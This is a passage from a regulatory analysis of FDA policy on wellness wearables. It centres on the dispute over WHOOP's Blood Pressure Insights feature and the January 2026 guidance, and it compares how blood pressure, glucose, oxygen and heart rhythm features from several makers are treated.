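Alder is an invented company, but the FDA has dealt with a real feature that closely resembles Morning Pressure. WHOOP, a Boston company, sells a screenless wristband that tracks sleep, exercise and recovery. In May 2025 it launched new hardware and a feature called Blood Pressure Insights. The FDA soon said the feature was an unauthorized medical device, but WHOOP refused to withdraw it. The agency changed its policy in January 2026 and closed the case that June, after WHOOP had modified the feature.

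### How the feature works

The app gives one blood pressure estimate a day. To set up the feature, the wearer enters readings from an ordinary cuff. The band then records heart rate, heart rate variability and the shape of the pulse wave during sleep. A model combines these with recovery data and "demographic factors" to estimate systolic and diastolic pressure that morning. According to WHOOP's *Blood Pressure Insights*, the app shows a range because the true value may be higher or lower than the estimate. It also charts trends over a week, a month and six months.

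In the version the FDA examined, the app gave a daily range and its midpoint, and showed the reading on a green, yellow and orange gauge.

WHOOP sells the feature only with its top membership, which also includes an FDA-cleared electrocardiogram feature. The hardware is called WHOOP MG, and Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) says "MG" stands for "medical grade". Karow considers this packaging the most damaging evidence against the company, because it places the blood pressure estimate next to real medical features while WHOOP denies that the estimate is a medical feature.

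### The FDA's arguments and WHOOP's answers

WHOOP met FDA staff on May 15 and May 27, 2025, and argued in a June 2 letter that the feature was not for diagnosing or treating anything, and that the Cures Act excluded it as healthy lifestyle software. The FDA disagreed, and WHOOP said it would keep selling the feature.

The FDA responded with its *Warning Letter* (2025), dated July 14, and published it the next day. The letter called the feature "adulterated" and "misbranded", which here meant that WHOOP had neither an approval nor a 510(k) notification for it. It also warned that the agency could seize products, seek an injunction or impose fines.

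The FDA's main argument was that the feature was intended for diagnosis, even though WHOOP made no such claim. The agency reasoned that the feature's purpose is to estimate blood pressure, and that such an estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing hypertension and hypotension (low blood pressure). It wrote that giving a daily range and midpoint instead of a live reading made no difference, because ordinary monitors often come with a stated range of uncertainty too.

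The FDA rejected the Cures Act exclusion for the same reason, since it covers only software unrelated to diagnosis. The agency added that the feature did not "maintain" or "encourage" a healthy lifestyle, because it implied that blood pressure causes wellness results. A user might conclude, for example, that high blood pressure was causing her poor sleep. WHOOP had weakened its case here by writing in its launch article that the effects of blood pressure on sleep, recovery and performance were "not well understood or widely studied".

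WHOOP answered that the feature shows how the body responds to training, stress and poor sleep. It compared the estimate to respiratory rate and heart rate variability, which wearables display without clearance. In *We Stand By Our Blood Pressure Insights Feature*, the company said the FDA's interpretation was inconsistent with the Cures Act.

Several outside observers also found the theory too broad. Gonzalez and colleagues counted five statements in the letter that blood pressure is "inherently" associated with disease. They argued that the same is true of oxygen saturation and heart rate, so the theory would disqualify many existing wellness products. Karow's example was the bathroom scale, which anyone can buy even though doctors use weight to diagnose obesity. The last step in the FDA's reasoning is the weak one, because a measurement can be useful for diagnosis even if some sellers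 don't intend it for that purpose.

The FDA also quoted WHOOP's website, which listed the feature as an example of "medical-grade health & performance insights". Karow calls this the "fatal phrase", but the FDA quoted it only when describing the website. Its reasoning on intended use relied on a different sentence from WHOOP, "Higher blood pressure may be an indicator of poor sleep", which it took as a sign that the feature was meant to identify high blood pressure. WHOOP did not defend "medical-grade" in either of its two website statements, and in one it wrote that the feature was no substitute for "clinical-grade monitors".

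The FDA's evidence from the product's design was the gauge. The agency wrote that its three colors indicated "a target blood pressure range", which suggests that some readings are better than others. WHOOP's website statements do not mention the colors. Karow objected that Garmin watches use similar colors for heart rate zones. The comparison is imperfect, because a heart rate zone shows how hard someone is exercising, while a color next to a resting blood pressure leads users to judge their health.

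WHOOP relied heavily on its disclaimers, saying it tells members during setup and in the app that the feature is not for medical decisions. The FDA replied that the disclaimers could not outweigh a design whose purpose was to estimate blood pressure, and cited "evidence of individuals using BPI [the feature] to monitor their hypertension." It did not say how many people did so or how it knew. Karow objected to this lack of detail and argued that some unintended use is acceptable if it leads people to healthier habits or a proper medical test.

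### The harm the FDA described

Finally, the FDA argued that the feature would fall outside the wellness policy even if its purpose were acceptable, because estimating blood pressure "is not a low-risk function". It described the danger of a falsely low reading in the most detail.

Suppose a wearer's true systolic pressure is 145, but the band usually estimates about 122. The wearer feels well, since hypertension often causes no symptoms. At a checkup, the cuff reads 147. The wearer mentions the band's lower readings at home, and the doctor diagnoses white coat hypertension, in which blood pressure is high in medical settings but normal elsewhere. Treatment is delayed or never starts. The FDA listed the possible results as stroke, heart attack, heart failure, kidney failure, cognitive decline and early death.

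WHOOP said it stood by the feature's accuracy, "which the FDA has not questioned". That was true of the warning letter, in which the FDA described the harm a wrong reading could cause but offered no evidence that WHOOP's readings were wrong or had hurt anyone. But WHOOP had not submitted the feature for review, so the lack of criticism did not mean the FDA had found it accurate.

### WHOOP keeps the feature on sale

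WHOOP replied on August 4, the last of the 15 business days the FDA had given it to respond, and refused to withdraw the feature. *The Boston Globe* obtained the reply from the company and quoted legal experts who called such a refusal uncommon. In its article *Whoop rolled out a tool that measures blood pressure* (2025), Chris Robertson, a law professor at Boston University, said WHOOP was "playing with fire". His colleague Frances Miller recalled that the genetic testing company 23andMe had given in after a similar letter in 2013, but would not predict the outcome this time, because the FDA had suffered large cuts and federal agencies had lost power. Experts interviewed by Healthcare Dive thought the FDA was unlikely to concede.

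The agency became stricter for a while. On September 16, the FDA published a safety notice, *Do Not Use Unauthorized Devices for Measuring Blood Pressure* (2025), which covered software features on smartwatches and smart rings "regardless of brand". It wrote that these products were neither solely for wellness nor low-risk. It also listed harms that were not in its letter to WHOOP, including unnecessary medical interventions after false alerts and inappropriate changes to medication.

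The FDA's position conflicted with statements by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, whose department includes the FDA. Kennedy had said he wanted every American to be wearing a wearable within four years, and FDA Law Blog's *HHS Divided* (2025) pointed out the "disconnect". WHOOP also cited the conflict in its August reply, writing that regulating the feature went against Kennedy's policy of "clearing away regulatory barriers so innovation can thrive".

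Karow goes further, saying that WHOOP tried to lobby Kennedy, and cites a post on the Instagram account of Will Ahmed, WHOOP's founder and chief executive. The reply and the post are evidence that WHOOP sought Kennedy's support, but they do not establish that he intervened in the case or influenced the guidance.

The January 2026 guidance did not end the dispute by itself. STAT's *After warning letter, Whoop and FDA in discussions* later reported that the company had still not resolved it, according to a senior health executive at WHOOP. The FDA closed the case more than five months after the date of the guidance, and only after WHOOP had changed the feature.

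### The original feature under the 2026 guidance

The 2026 guidance affects each of the FDA's arguments differently:

| The FDA's argument in 2025 | Under the 2026 guidance |
|---|---|
| A blood pressure estimate is inherently diagnostic | Dropped: the estimate can have a purely wellness purpose |
| Estimating blood pressure is not low-risk | Dropped for a band like Example 7, if its maker has validated the values |
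| The FDA actively regulates similar products | Kept in the text, but Example 7 qualifies anyway |
| WHOOP called its insights "medical-grade" | Kept, and now an explicit bar |
| "Higher blood pressure may be an indicator of poor sleep" | Probably dropped: makers may relate readings to sleep |
| Disclaimers cannot outweigh the design | Kept in principle: the interface and functions still count |
| Some people use the feature to monitor hypertension | Unanswered |
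| The gauge has colors that indicate a target range | Unanswered |

The feature's basic purpose would pass A1, because helping people understand sleep, stress and recovery is a wellness use. The feature would also pass A3 if the FDA treats it like Example 7, since both products are wristbands that estimate blood pressure with an optical sensor. The guidance doesn't address initialization with a cuff. Karow argued that needing a medical device for setup suggests that a feature has a medical function. But this requirement also gives WHOOP's customers a reason to keep a cuff, which fits the condition that a wellness product must not replace a cleared device.

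The marketing has other problems. WHOOP's *Blood Pressure Insights for Performance, Sleep, and Recovery* promotes the feature alongside statements that people with "high blood pressure" tend to have lower exercise capacity and that managing blood pressure could protect thinking skills in later life. The first statement names a disease in promotional material for a sensor, and the second implies a health benefit well beyond a night's sleep. The page also says the membership provides "medical-grade" insights and lists the blood pressure feature first among them. It is undated, but it says the FDA considers the feature an unapproved medical device, so WHOOP probably wrote it before the case closed. Other makers should check their old articles as carefully as their current advertisements.

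One of WHOOP's disclaimers could also cause trouble, because it is unclear whether a disclaimer may name a disease. In it, WHOOP states that the feature cannot diagnose, treat or manage any condition, "including hypertension". WHOOP could avoid the problem by deleting those two words.

WHOOP would also need to show that it had validated the estimates. It says it trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members and checked the results against cuff readings. In its article on performance, WHOOP describes the testing as internal and says no one has independently validated the feature. The FDA accepts internal testing as evidence, but the size of the training set is weak evidence of accuracy. The set averages about three nights per member, which is useful for learning how people differ but offers few chances to observe changes in one person's blood pressure.

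Testing those changes is more important because the model uses demographic factors. The FDA's draft would call for a change test for a medical version. WHOOP's descriptions of the feature do not give its mean error or standard deviation, so customers cannot tell how well it performs.

### What a colored gauge may show

The FDA did not mention color in the 2026 guidance, even though the colored gauge had been part of its case against WHOOP six months earlier. The closest rule is the ban on diagnostic thresholds in a sensor product's interface. Loeb & Loeb raised essentially the same problem in January when it asked whether a product could set any limits on normal ranges.

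A gauge that is green below a systolic pressure of 120, yellow from 120 to 129 and orange from 130 would probably violate the ban, even without labels. Its colors change at the values US cardiology guidelines use to separate normal, elevated and hypertensive readings, so a reading of 132 would be classified as hypertensive by color alone.

At the FDA's February 2026 town hall, Deoras said a notification should not use colors or sounds that characterize a reading as abnormal. He also said its trigger may align with a clinical threshold, as long as the notification does not state the number or name the disease. His example was a resting heart rate of 100 beats per minute, which doctors use to define tachycardia (an abnormally fast heart rate). His answer on thresholds gives Alder more freedom than the written guidance suggests, because Alder could send a notification at 130 if it left out the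 figure.

Neither answer settles the question for a gauge. A gauge displays a number and a color together, so a wearer who sees 129 in yellow and 130 in orange can work out the threshold. A gauge is therefore harder to defend than a notification with a hidden trigger. The ban on colors that suggest abnormality presumably applies to gauges too, since the FDA would have little reason to forbid an orange warning but allow orange on a permanent display.

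A maker could instead set the colors around the wearer's own usual range. This avoids clinical thresholds, but someone whose pressure is usually 152 would see green at 152, which would encourage the false reassurance that worried the FDA in 2025. A single neutral color with a marker for the usual range is safer because it avoids clinical thresholds and shows a change without implying that the usual level is healthy.

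### What WHOOP changed

According to Karow, WHOOP had removed "medical" and "clinical grade" from its descriptions of the feature by January 21, 2026. Karow could find no other change to the interface or marketing at that point. A WHOOP spokesperson later told MedTech Dive that the company had adjusted "the dial boundaries" to keep people from thinking the feature was classifying blood pressure clinically. Karow's account suggests that WHOOP adjusted the dial after the new guidance.

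In Fierce Biotech's *FDA drops blood pressure device enforcement against Whoop*, WHOOP describes "targeted modifications" to the feature and its labeling, and calls the changes "purely visual". PhoneArena similarly says WHOOP was mainly relabeling the tool. The description may be accurate, but it understates the importance of the change, because a visual change can alter what wearers are told about their blood pressure. For example, if a company moves the end of the green zone from 120 to 135, a reading of 128 changes from yellow to green while the estimate stays the same.

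Those figures are only an illustration. WHOOP's spokesperson did not say where the boundaries were before, where they are now, or whether the colors remain, so another maker cannot use the company's description to copy the design that satisfied the FDA.

WHOOP also changed the initialization from one cuff reading to three, according to earlier and later versions of its article. Three readings should give a steadier starting point, because a single one can be unusually high or low. WHOOP doesn't connect this change to the FDA in either version. The change affects how the feature works, so it does not fit the description "purely visual".

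### What the closeout letter covers

The FDA closed the case with its *Closeout Letter* (2026), dated June 17 and published June 23. Citing WHOOP's changes and the updated guidance, the agency wrote that it does not intend to enforce the device requirements for the feature "as modified". The letter does not describe the modifications. It also does not mention accuracy or validation, so it does not show whether the FDA examined WHOOP's test results.

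The FDA's letter covers only the modified version of this feature, not WHOOP's other features or later changes to this one. The agency gave WHOOP a contact for questions about future changes. WHOOP has described the feature as a beta and told members to expect updates that may affect their trends. If it moved the dial boundaries again or added advice about the readings, it could not rely on the letter for the new version.

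The letter is also not a clearance or a decision on whether the feature is a device, so WHOOP never got a ruling on its Cures Act argument.

SGI Europe, a sporting goods trade publication, says the outcome "sets a precedent" and that the test is now "intent and interface, not the measurement itself". Its description of the test is a fair summary of the policy change, except that it omits the validation requirement. Calling the outcome a precedent goes too far, because the FDA did not promise to treat similar features the same way. A competitor can still cite the case as an example of what the agency has tolerated.

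### Whether the FDA corrected a mistake or retreated

SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature* reports that Ahmed called the closeout "a major development" and welcomed the guidance for clarifying the distinction between wellness products and medical devices. Critics of the warning letter thought the FDA had abandoned a theory that should never have applied. Gonzalez and colleagues had argued that the FDA's earlier guidance made medical claims decisive. On this view, the 2026 guidance made the treatment of blood pressure consistent with that of oxygen saturation and heart rate.

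The argument that the new guidance is a retreat is based on the FDA's statements about safety. In September 2025, the agency told the public not to use any unauthorized wearable that estimates blood pressure. Less than four months later, it treated such a band as low-risk in Example 7 of the guidance. Covington confirms that the guidance departs from both the warning letter and the safety notice. The guidance cites no new study of accuracy or harm to explain the difference.

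Officials have given only general reasons for the change. Henry Roberts said at the town hall that as the agency gains experience with a type of product, it can "apply learnings" to how it regulates devices. He did not say what it had learned about blood pressure. The Congressional Research Service attributes the update to advancing technology and a growing lack of regulatory clarity. Those reasons could explain why the FDA updated its guidance, but not why it changed its assessment of the risk.

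The critics are right about intended use. The "inherently associated" theory had no clear limit, and the new approach of examining claims, screens and functions is something companies can act on. Their argument about risk is weaker. Gonzalez and colleagues wrote that wrong oxygen or heart rate readings can also have serious consequences, but that could equally justify more caution about those readings. The FDA had also said that blood pressure readings were a specific concern because people with hypertension often feel no symptoms that would make them doubt a reassuring number.

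The new conditions reduce that risk only partly. Validation should make large errors less common, but the FDA sets no minimum accuracy. Someone with undiagnosed hypertension could still trust a falsely low estimate, despite the ban on medical claims. WHOOP also no longer has to report deaths or serious injuries that the modified feature may have contributed to, so the FDA will find it harder to learn whether its earlier warning was justified.

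## Glucose, oxygen and heart rhythm readings

The readings listed in the FDA's new sensor passage include blood pressure, glucose, oxygen saturation and heart rate variability. The FDA then lists products it still considers medical, including blood pressure monitors, blood glucose meters, continuous glucose monitors, and devices that record and analyze electrocardiograms. Electrocardiograms appear only on the medical list, but blood pressure and glucose appear on both, so a maker has to look at its sensor and its claims to know whether its product is medical.

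### Glucose estimates without piercing the skin

A watch or ring that estimates glucose with light can qualify as a wellness product if it meets the six conditions for sensor readings. A figure such as 104 mg/dL (milligrams of glucose per deciliter of blood) looks like a reading from a blood meter, so the maker must validate it. The sensor does not have to be optical, because the FDA mentions optical sensing only as an example. *A fully integrated smart ring for daily biochemical monitoring* describes a prototype that draws out sweat by osmosis and measures its glucose, and reports strong agreement with blood meters and continuous monitors in healthy people and people with type 1 diabetes.

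The main difficulty in non-invasive glucose monitoring is validation. Budhraja (2026), in *Non-Invasive Glucose Monitoring*, written for the company Sahha, explains that a sensor must separate glucose from water, temperature, skin tone, blood flow and movement, all of which vary more than glucose does. Budhraja found that the FDA had cleared no non-invasive glucose device as of September 2026. TechRepublic's *Wearables for Blood Sugar Tracking* reported that Apple had not launched its glucose technology by June, and Gonzales (2026), in *Samsung Galaxy Watch Blood Sugar Tracking*, described Samsung's as a rumor.

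Some companies infer glucose from other signals, such as the pulse wave, but these signals may contain little information about glucose. The review *Update on Patient Self-Testing with Portable and Wearable Devices* describes a study in which models predicted 44 blood test results from heart rate, skin temperature, activity and the skin's electrical properties. The correlation with laboratory results was below 0.5 for every test, so the predictions accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in each.

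Devices that try to detect glucose itself have done better. In *Real-World Evaluation of a Near-Infrared Spectroscopy–based Noninvasive Glucose Monitoring Device in Adults*, people with type 2 diabetes calibrated a near-infrared device with ten pairs of readings, then used it alongside an ordinary fingerstick meter for more than 21 days. The researchers compared 2,616 pairs from 48 people and found an average error of 16.3, measured in mg/dL when glucose was below 100 mg/dL and as a percentage above that. About 70% of the device's readings were within 20% of the meter's. If the meter showed 120 mg/dL, the other 30% would be below 96 or above 144.

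The lowest published average error that Budhraja cites for a non-invasive glucose sensor is 11.1%, which the company Know Labs reported in 2024 for tests under controlled conditions. The makers of two leading continuous glucose monitors report average errors of 8.2% and 9.2%, though an independent comparison found 13.6% for one of them.

These percentages can make a wellness product look better than it is, because glucose varies less in people without diabetes. Suppose a healthy wearer's glucose averages 100 mg/dL with a standard deviation of 15. A ring that displayed "100" all day would have an average error of only about 12%, but it wouldn't show how meals affect the wearer's glucose, which is the main reason a healthy person would buy it. A maker should therefore test the product before and after meals and report how well it tracks the rise in glucose, as well as the average error.

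### The FDA's 2024 warning

On February 21, 2024, the FDA told the public not to buy or use any smartwatch or smart ring marketed as measuring blood glucose without piercing the skin. The warning, *Do Not Use Smartwatches or Smart Rings to Measure Blood Glucose Levels* (2024), covers every brand, and the agency said dozens of companies were making such products. It was mainly concerned about people with diabetes, who can become confused, fall into a coma or die within hours if a wrong reading leads them to take too much insulin.

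The warning was still on the FDA's website on February 19, 2026, six weeks after the new guidance, and the agency does not appear to have withdrawn it since. The FDA therefore lets companies sell a validated optical ring for wellness while advising people not to buy one. The harm it described comes from treatment decisions, which a wellness product may not guide. But the FDA addressed its advice to all consumers, including those without diabetes, so the difference in purpose does not fully resolve the conflict. The guidance better indicates what the FDA will enforce, but makers should still expect customers and retailers to find the warning.

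### Two glucose-related products

Actxa, a wearables company, announced an optical technology called BGEM Glucose Range in January 2026. Notebookcheck reports that it gives a range instead of an exact value and that some groups of users should not rely on it. The range is unlikely to be a problem, since the FDA accepts ranges from an optical sensor in Example 9. But the company's announcement in Digitimes calls the technology "Medical-Grade", a phrase the FDA bars. NXTmag's *Actxa Unveils Next-Generation Non-Invasive Glucose Monitoring Technology* lists tracking the risk of a disease, type 2 diabetes, among the technology's uses. Using either claim in the United States would take the product outside the wellness policy.

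Actxa's Core Smart Ring has a related feature that labels glucose "Normal" or "Elevated". If Actxa set the cutoff between those labels at a value doctors use to diagnose diabetes or prediabetes, the ring would probably violate the ban on diagnostic thresholds, even if it never displayed the number.

In August 2026, Google introduced a feature for its watches and Fitbit bands that tracks insulin resistance trends without estimating glucose. Insulin resistance means the body responds poorly to insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and it often precedes type 2 diabetes. The software looks for changes over time in resting heart rate, sleep, skin temperature and activity, according to pharmaphorum's *Google adds insulin resistance tracker to wearables*. Google says in *Track subtle changes in your body with Health Guardian features on Pixel* that the feature is for general wellness.

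Because the feature shows no glucose value, the validation condition may not apply. Its name could be a bigger problem, since the FDA bars references to "clinical conditions" and insulin resistance is arguably one. Google calls the same feature "metabolic stress trends" in Japan and Mexico, which would be safer in the United States too. Remarks by Google's staff could also matter. Deccan Chronicle's *Google Wearables to Track Insulin Resistance in Consumer Tech First* quotes Francis Ho, Google's lead Pixel Watch product manager, as saying that insulin resistance can become more serious "if left untreated". The word "untreated" implies a medical condition, even though Ho also said the aim was not to diagnose or treat anything.

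Budhraja found no published performance data for the feature as sold. In a related study of 1,165 people, a model using only wearable and demographic data identified 60% of those with insulin resistance and correctly ruled it out in 80% of those without it. If a quarter of wearers had insulin resistance, half of the people such a model flagged would not have it. The study classified people at one point in time, so its results don't show how well Google's feature tracks changes over time.

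### Microneedles and continuous glucose monitors

The microneedle sensor in Example 8 is for people without diabetes who want to understand their insulin response to certain foods. The FDA accepts that purpose if the company has validated the glucose values, and the sensor does not qualify as a general wellness product only because it pierces the skin. McGuireWoods writes that "minimally or non-invasive technology" can qualify for this purpose, but under Example 8 only non-invasive technology can.

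Biolinq Shine, a forearm patch with an array of tiny sensors that sit in the skin, went through FDA review. The agency granted its De Novo request in September 2025, making it a class II prescription device for people aged 22 or older who do not use insulin. The patch shows glucose as a colored light, and a phone app gives more detail. Innolitics' *Biolinq Shine Autonomous Time-in-Range Microsensor* reproduces the FDA's order and summarizes a study of 247 people:

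| Light | Glucose range (mg/dL) | Agreement with the laboratory method |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Below 70 | 73.9% |
| Blue | 70–180 | 79.8% |
| Yellow | 181–400 | 86.2% |

The FDA's order named two health risks: a wrong glucose category and a user misunderstanding what the device shows. Neither is an injury from the sensors. Because an optical ring doesn't pierce the skin, it could reach customers without review even if it gave worse information.

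A continuous glucose monitor also pierces the skin, usually with a thin filament that measures glucose in the fluid between cells. It remains a medical device even when sold without a prescription. The FDA first cleared Dexcom's Stelo for over-the-counter sale to adults in March 2024, and on June 12, 2026, it extended the clearance to people aged two and older who don't use insulin. Stelo's permitted uses include helping people understand how diet and exercise affect their glucose. That is close to the wellness purpose in Example 8, but it did not exempt Stelo from review. Participants in an earlier study reported local infections, skin irritation and pain, so piercing the skin carries some risk, though the harm is usually mild.

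Abbott sells a similar monitor, Lingo, for adults who do not use insulin. Athletech News reports that the wearables company Ultrahuman includes Lingo in a service that starts at $99 a month. Chandra (2026) said in *Google Health announces a strategic partnership with Abbott* that Google would combine Lingo's readings with data on meals, workouts and sleep. Apple Watches can already display readings from Dexcom monitors. The FDA excluded such displays from its 2024 warning because the glucose data comes from an authorized device. A wellness app can probably show this data too, since the wearable in Example 9 displays values from cleared devices. The monitor would still be a medical device, and the app would lose its wellness status if it suggested an insulin dose.

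### Oxygen during exercise and oxygen in medicine

Oxygen saturation is the percentage of hemoglobin carrying oxygen. It is 95% or more in most healthy people at sea level and falls at high altitude. The FDA accepted wellness oximeters before it revised the guidance. According to a footnote in its *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), the agency does not review oximeters sold for sport, aviation or wellness before they go on sale. When the FDA added oxygen saturation to Example 5 in January 2026, it was mostly writing down its existing practice. Apple, for instance, already offered its watch's Blood Oxygen app for fitness and wellness only.

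A maker should validate its oxygen readings even though Example 5 doesn't mention validation, because a reading of 94% looks the same on a watch as on a hospital monitor.

Medical oximeters need FDA clearance, including those sold without a prescription. Manufacturers test them in a laboratory, where healthy volunteers breathe air with progressively less oxygen, and compare the oximeter's readings with arterial blood samples. The usual measure of accuracy is the root mean square error, which gives large errors more weight than small ones. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reports an error of 1.6% across a range of skin tones. If the errors averaged zero and followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of the sensor's readings would be within 1.6 percentage points of the blood test.

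One watch can contain both wellness functions and functions that need FDA review. The FDA's 2025 draft describes a wellness oximeter that supplies data to software, which notifies users of a sleep apnea event. The notification needs review, and the FDA may then consider how the oximeter affects it. A company that plans to add such a feature later should keep better records of its oxygen tests than the wellness policy requires.

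### Errors by skin tone

Pulse oximeters can be less accurate on darker skin. They usually err by reading too high, which can hide a dangerous lack of oxygen. The FDA's draft cites laboratory studies that found accuracy differences between people with light and dark skin, especially at low oxygen saturations. In 2022, an FDA advisory panel concluded from the clinical evidence on prescription oximeters that these differences put patients with dark skin at greater risk. It added that other factors, such as poor blood flow, explain part of the gap.

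In the January 2025 draft, the FDA recommends that makers of medical oximeters test for these differences. KTVZ reports that the agency wants tests with at least 150 healthy participants, at least a quarter of them in each of the skin color groups on the Monk scale, and instructions warning that skin pigmentation may affect performance. The FDA also plans to publish a list of oximeters that makers have shown to perform comparably across skin tones. The agency generally intends to finish its review within 30 days if an existing oximeter only needs new labeling to reflect such data.

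The draft is not final. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that finishing it was a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027. According to RAPS, the device industry trade groups AdvaMed and MDMA say the recommendations depart from the international standard for oximeters, and AdvaMed says the FDA has not justified the extra clinical testing. Some companies have nevertheless released products to address the problem. Besides the Philips sensor, 3BL Media's *Medtronic receives FDA clearance for Nellcor™ pulse* announces a new signal processor that Medtronic designed for more consistent readings across skin tones.

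The FDA excluded wellness oximeters from the draft, so finalizing it would not require their makers to test anyone with dark skin. This matters for the hiking use in Example 5 because hikers at high altitude have lower saturation than usual, and differences in accuracy by skin tone tend to be larger at low saturation. Cold hands also have poor circulation, which the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* lists as a cause of error. A test on warm, rested volunteers at sea level would miss both problems. A maker that sells to hikers should test at the saturations they will reach and report the results separately for light, medium and dark skin.

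### Heart rate, heart rate variability and electrocardiograms

A wellness product may show heart rate and heart rate variability, but not an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. WHOOP therefore needed clearance for its ECG feature, even though it offers heart rate variability as part of a recovery score.

The FDA does not explain the difference, but the reason may be how the readings are used. Runners use heart rate to set their pace, and many people use heart rate variability to judge how well they have recovered from training. An ECG trace has few uses apart from examining the heart. Doctors use its shape and timing to diagnose rhythm disorders such as atrial fibrillation, in which the upper chambers of the heart beat chaotically and the pulse becomes irregular.

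Whether a wearable counts as a general wellness product depends on more than its type of sensor. Many chest straps for athletes detect the heart's electrical signal but show only beats per minute, which is closer to the accepted use in Example 5 than to an ECG. If the maker added a screen showing the trace, or software that labeled the rhythm, the strap would be more like the products on the medical list.

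An optical sensor times the pulse, and software can use those times either to calculate heart rate variability or to look for atrial fibrillation. For example, one wearer's beats might be 980, 1,020, 990 and 1,030 milliseconds apart, and another's 800, 1,100, 600 and 950. A common measure of variability is the square root of the average squared difference between neighboring gaps, which is 37 milliseconds for the first wearer and 393 for the second. An app that treats high variability as a sign of good recovery could report good recovery for the second wearer, whose irregular pulse may need medical attention.

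A maker can prevent this by withholding the score when the pulse is too irregular. It could also add the permitted notice suggesting an evaluation, but it could not write "possible atrial fibrillation" or advertise the feature as a way to detect rhythm problems.

Alerts about heart rate alone can more easily qualify as general wellness features. Google describes its high and low heart rate alerts that way, which is consistent with the resting heart rate notification that Deoras accepted at the town hall.

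### The readings compared

In this table, "wellness" means that a product can qualify if it also meets the policy's other conditions.

| Reading | Example product | Before January 2026 | Now | Deciding condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure, optical | WHOOP Blood Pressure Insights | Device, according to the FDA | Wellness | Validated values and no medical claims |
| Glucose, non-invasive | Actxa Core Smart Ring | Device; the FDA warned against all such products | Wellness in principle; the warning remains | Validated values and no medical claims |
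| Glucose, sensors in the skin | Biolinq Shine | Device | Device | Pierces the skin |
| Glucose, continuous monitor | Dexcom Stelo, Abbott Lingo | Device, even without a prescription | Device | Pierces the skin |
| Insulin resistance trend | Google Pixel Watch | No specific FDA policy | Unclear; Google calls it wellness | Whether the name refers to a clinical condition |
| Oxygen saturation, exercise | Apple Watch | Wellness in practice | Wellness, in Example 5 | Exercise or recreational purpose |
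| Oxygen saturation, medical | Philips clip sensor | Device | Device | Medical purpose |
| Heart rate and its variability | Fitbit, WHOOP | Wellness | Wellness | No detection of rhythm disorders |
| Electrocardiogram | WHOOP's ECG feature | Device | Device | Records and analyzes the heart's electrical activity |

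## Choose between a wellness product and FDA clearance

Alder could keep Morning Pressure as a wellness feature or submit it to the FDA and sell it as a medical device. Before January 2026, the FDA's position allowed only the second option for a product that displayed blood pressure. Companies have since taken both routes, sometimes for very similar functions.

### Blood pressure on the wellness route

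Samsung (2026) announced its US blood pressure feature for the Galaxy Watch4 and later models on March 31, 84 days after the FDA issued the guidance. Most of the development was probably already done, because Samsung had offered the feature in some other countries since 2020, according to Android Authority's *Samsung brings BP monitoring to Galaxy Watches in the US* (2026). Samsung told Android Authority that the feature is not for medical use, needs no FDA clearance and follows the January guidance.

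The watch displays systolic and diastolic pressure. Users initialize it with an upper-arm cuff, bought separately, and repeat this every 28 days. Samsung instructs them to sit with their back supported and legs uncrossed, rest for at least five minutes, and then stay still and silent during the measurement. Clinics use much the same routine because it improves the reading, so a wellness company has a good reason to ask for it. But a number taken this way has no obvious connection to sleep or recovery, and Alder's overnight estimate on a recovery screen is easier to defend as wellness.

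Samsung's announcement has a bigger problem because it discusses disease. Samsung says that 119.9 million US adults have high blood pressure and warns that the condition can lead to heart disease and stroke when poorly managed. It then says the feature isn't for preventing or diagnosing high blood pressure, but even that denial could violate the bar on disease references. Samsung also groups the feature with others, including its FDA-authorized sleep apnea and heart rhythm features, much as WHOOP sold its own estimate alongside a cleared electrocardiogram. Publication by a large company isn't a good enough reason for Alder to copy this text.

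Oura was more cautious about what it displays. Its Blood Pressure Signals feature, announced in May 2026, shows how blood pressure patterns change overnight and how they relate to sleep, stress and exercise. It does not show systolic or diastolic figures, MedTech Dive reported. The validation condition therefore probably doesn't apply, but the other five do.

Oura was less cautious in its marketing. *ŌURA Introduces The World’s Smallest Smart Ring* says the feature alerts members to "signs of increasing blood pressure" and helps them take "preventative action". It adds that a missing overnight drop can be an early warning sign of cardiovascular risk. A wellness product with sensors cannot be intended to prevent disease, and "cardiovascular risk" comes close to naming one. Oura's website more carefully says the ring lets members know about "a pattern worth looking into", which is closer to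 the notice the FDA permits. Both versions refer to "cardiovascular strain", which sounds medical but is not a standard diagnosis. Leaving out the numbers may have spared Oura the validation condition, but the limits on claims still apply.

The $399 Signal Ring is at the other extreme. Vargas (2026), in *This smart ring makes a blood pressure promise*, reported in July that the ring's maker promised systolic and diastolic readings without cuff calibration, but the ring had no FDA clearance and the maker had not published its clinical results. The guidance doesn't require publication, so the ring could qualify as a wellness product if the maker has good test results on file. Customers can't tell whether it does, and Vargas sensibly recommends keeping the arm cuff.

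### Products whose makers went to the FDA

Aktiia's G0 system does nearly the same thing as Samsung's watch, but the FDA cleared it for over-the-counter sale on July 2, 2025 (K250415). The clearance appears in the FDA's *Medical Devices that Incorporate Sensor-based Digital Health Technology*. The system consists of a wristband with an optical sensor, an arm cuff and an app. It is cleared for spot checks of blood pressure and pulse rate at home by adults aged 22 to 59 with a wrist circumference of 14 to 21 cm. The user must initialize the band with the cuff every 24 hours, according to the FDA documents that Innolitics reproduces.

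Aktiia's cleared product needs a cuff reading every day, while Samsung's wellness product needs one every four weeks. The longer interval doesn't show that Samsung's estimates stay accurate for longer, because Samsung chose it without FDA review. A medical device maker has to support the interval on its label with evidence that the FDA reviews, and that evidence is much easier to collect for one day than for 28.

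Aktiia needed clearance for its G0 band under the FDA's position at the time, and the agency sent WHOOP its warning letter twelve days after granting that clearance. Today, Aktiia could probably sell a similar band as a wellness product if it dropped its medical claims. But it could not then offer the band as a blood pressure monitor, which is how *Hilo by Aktiia* (Kudela, 2025) introduced it to customers.

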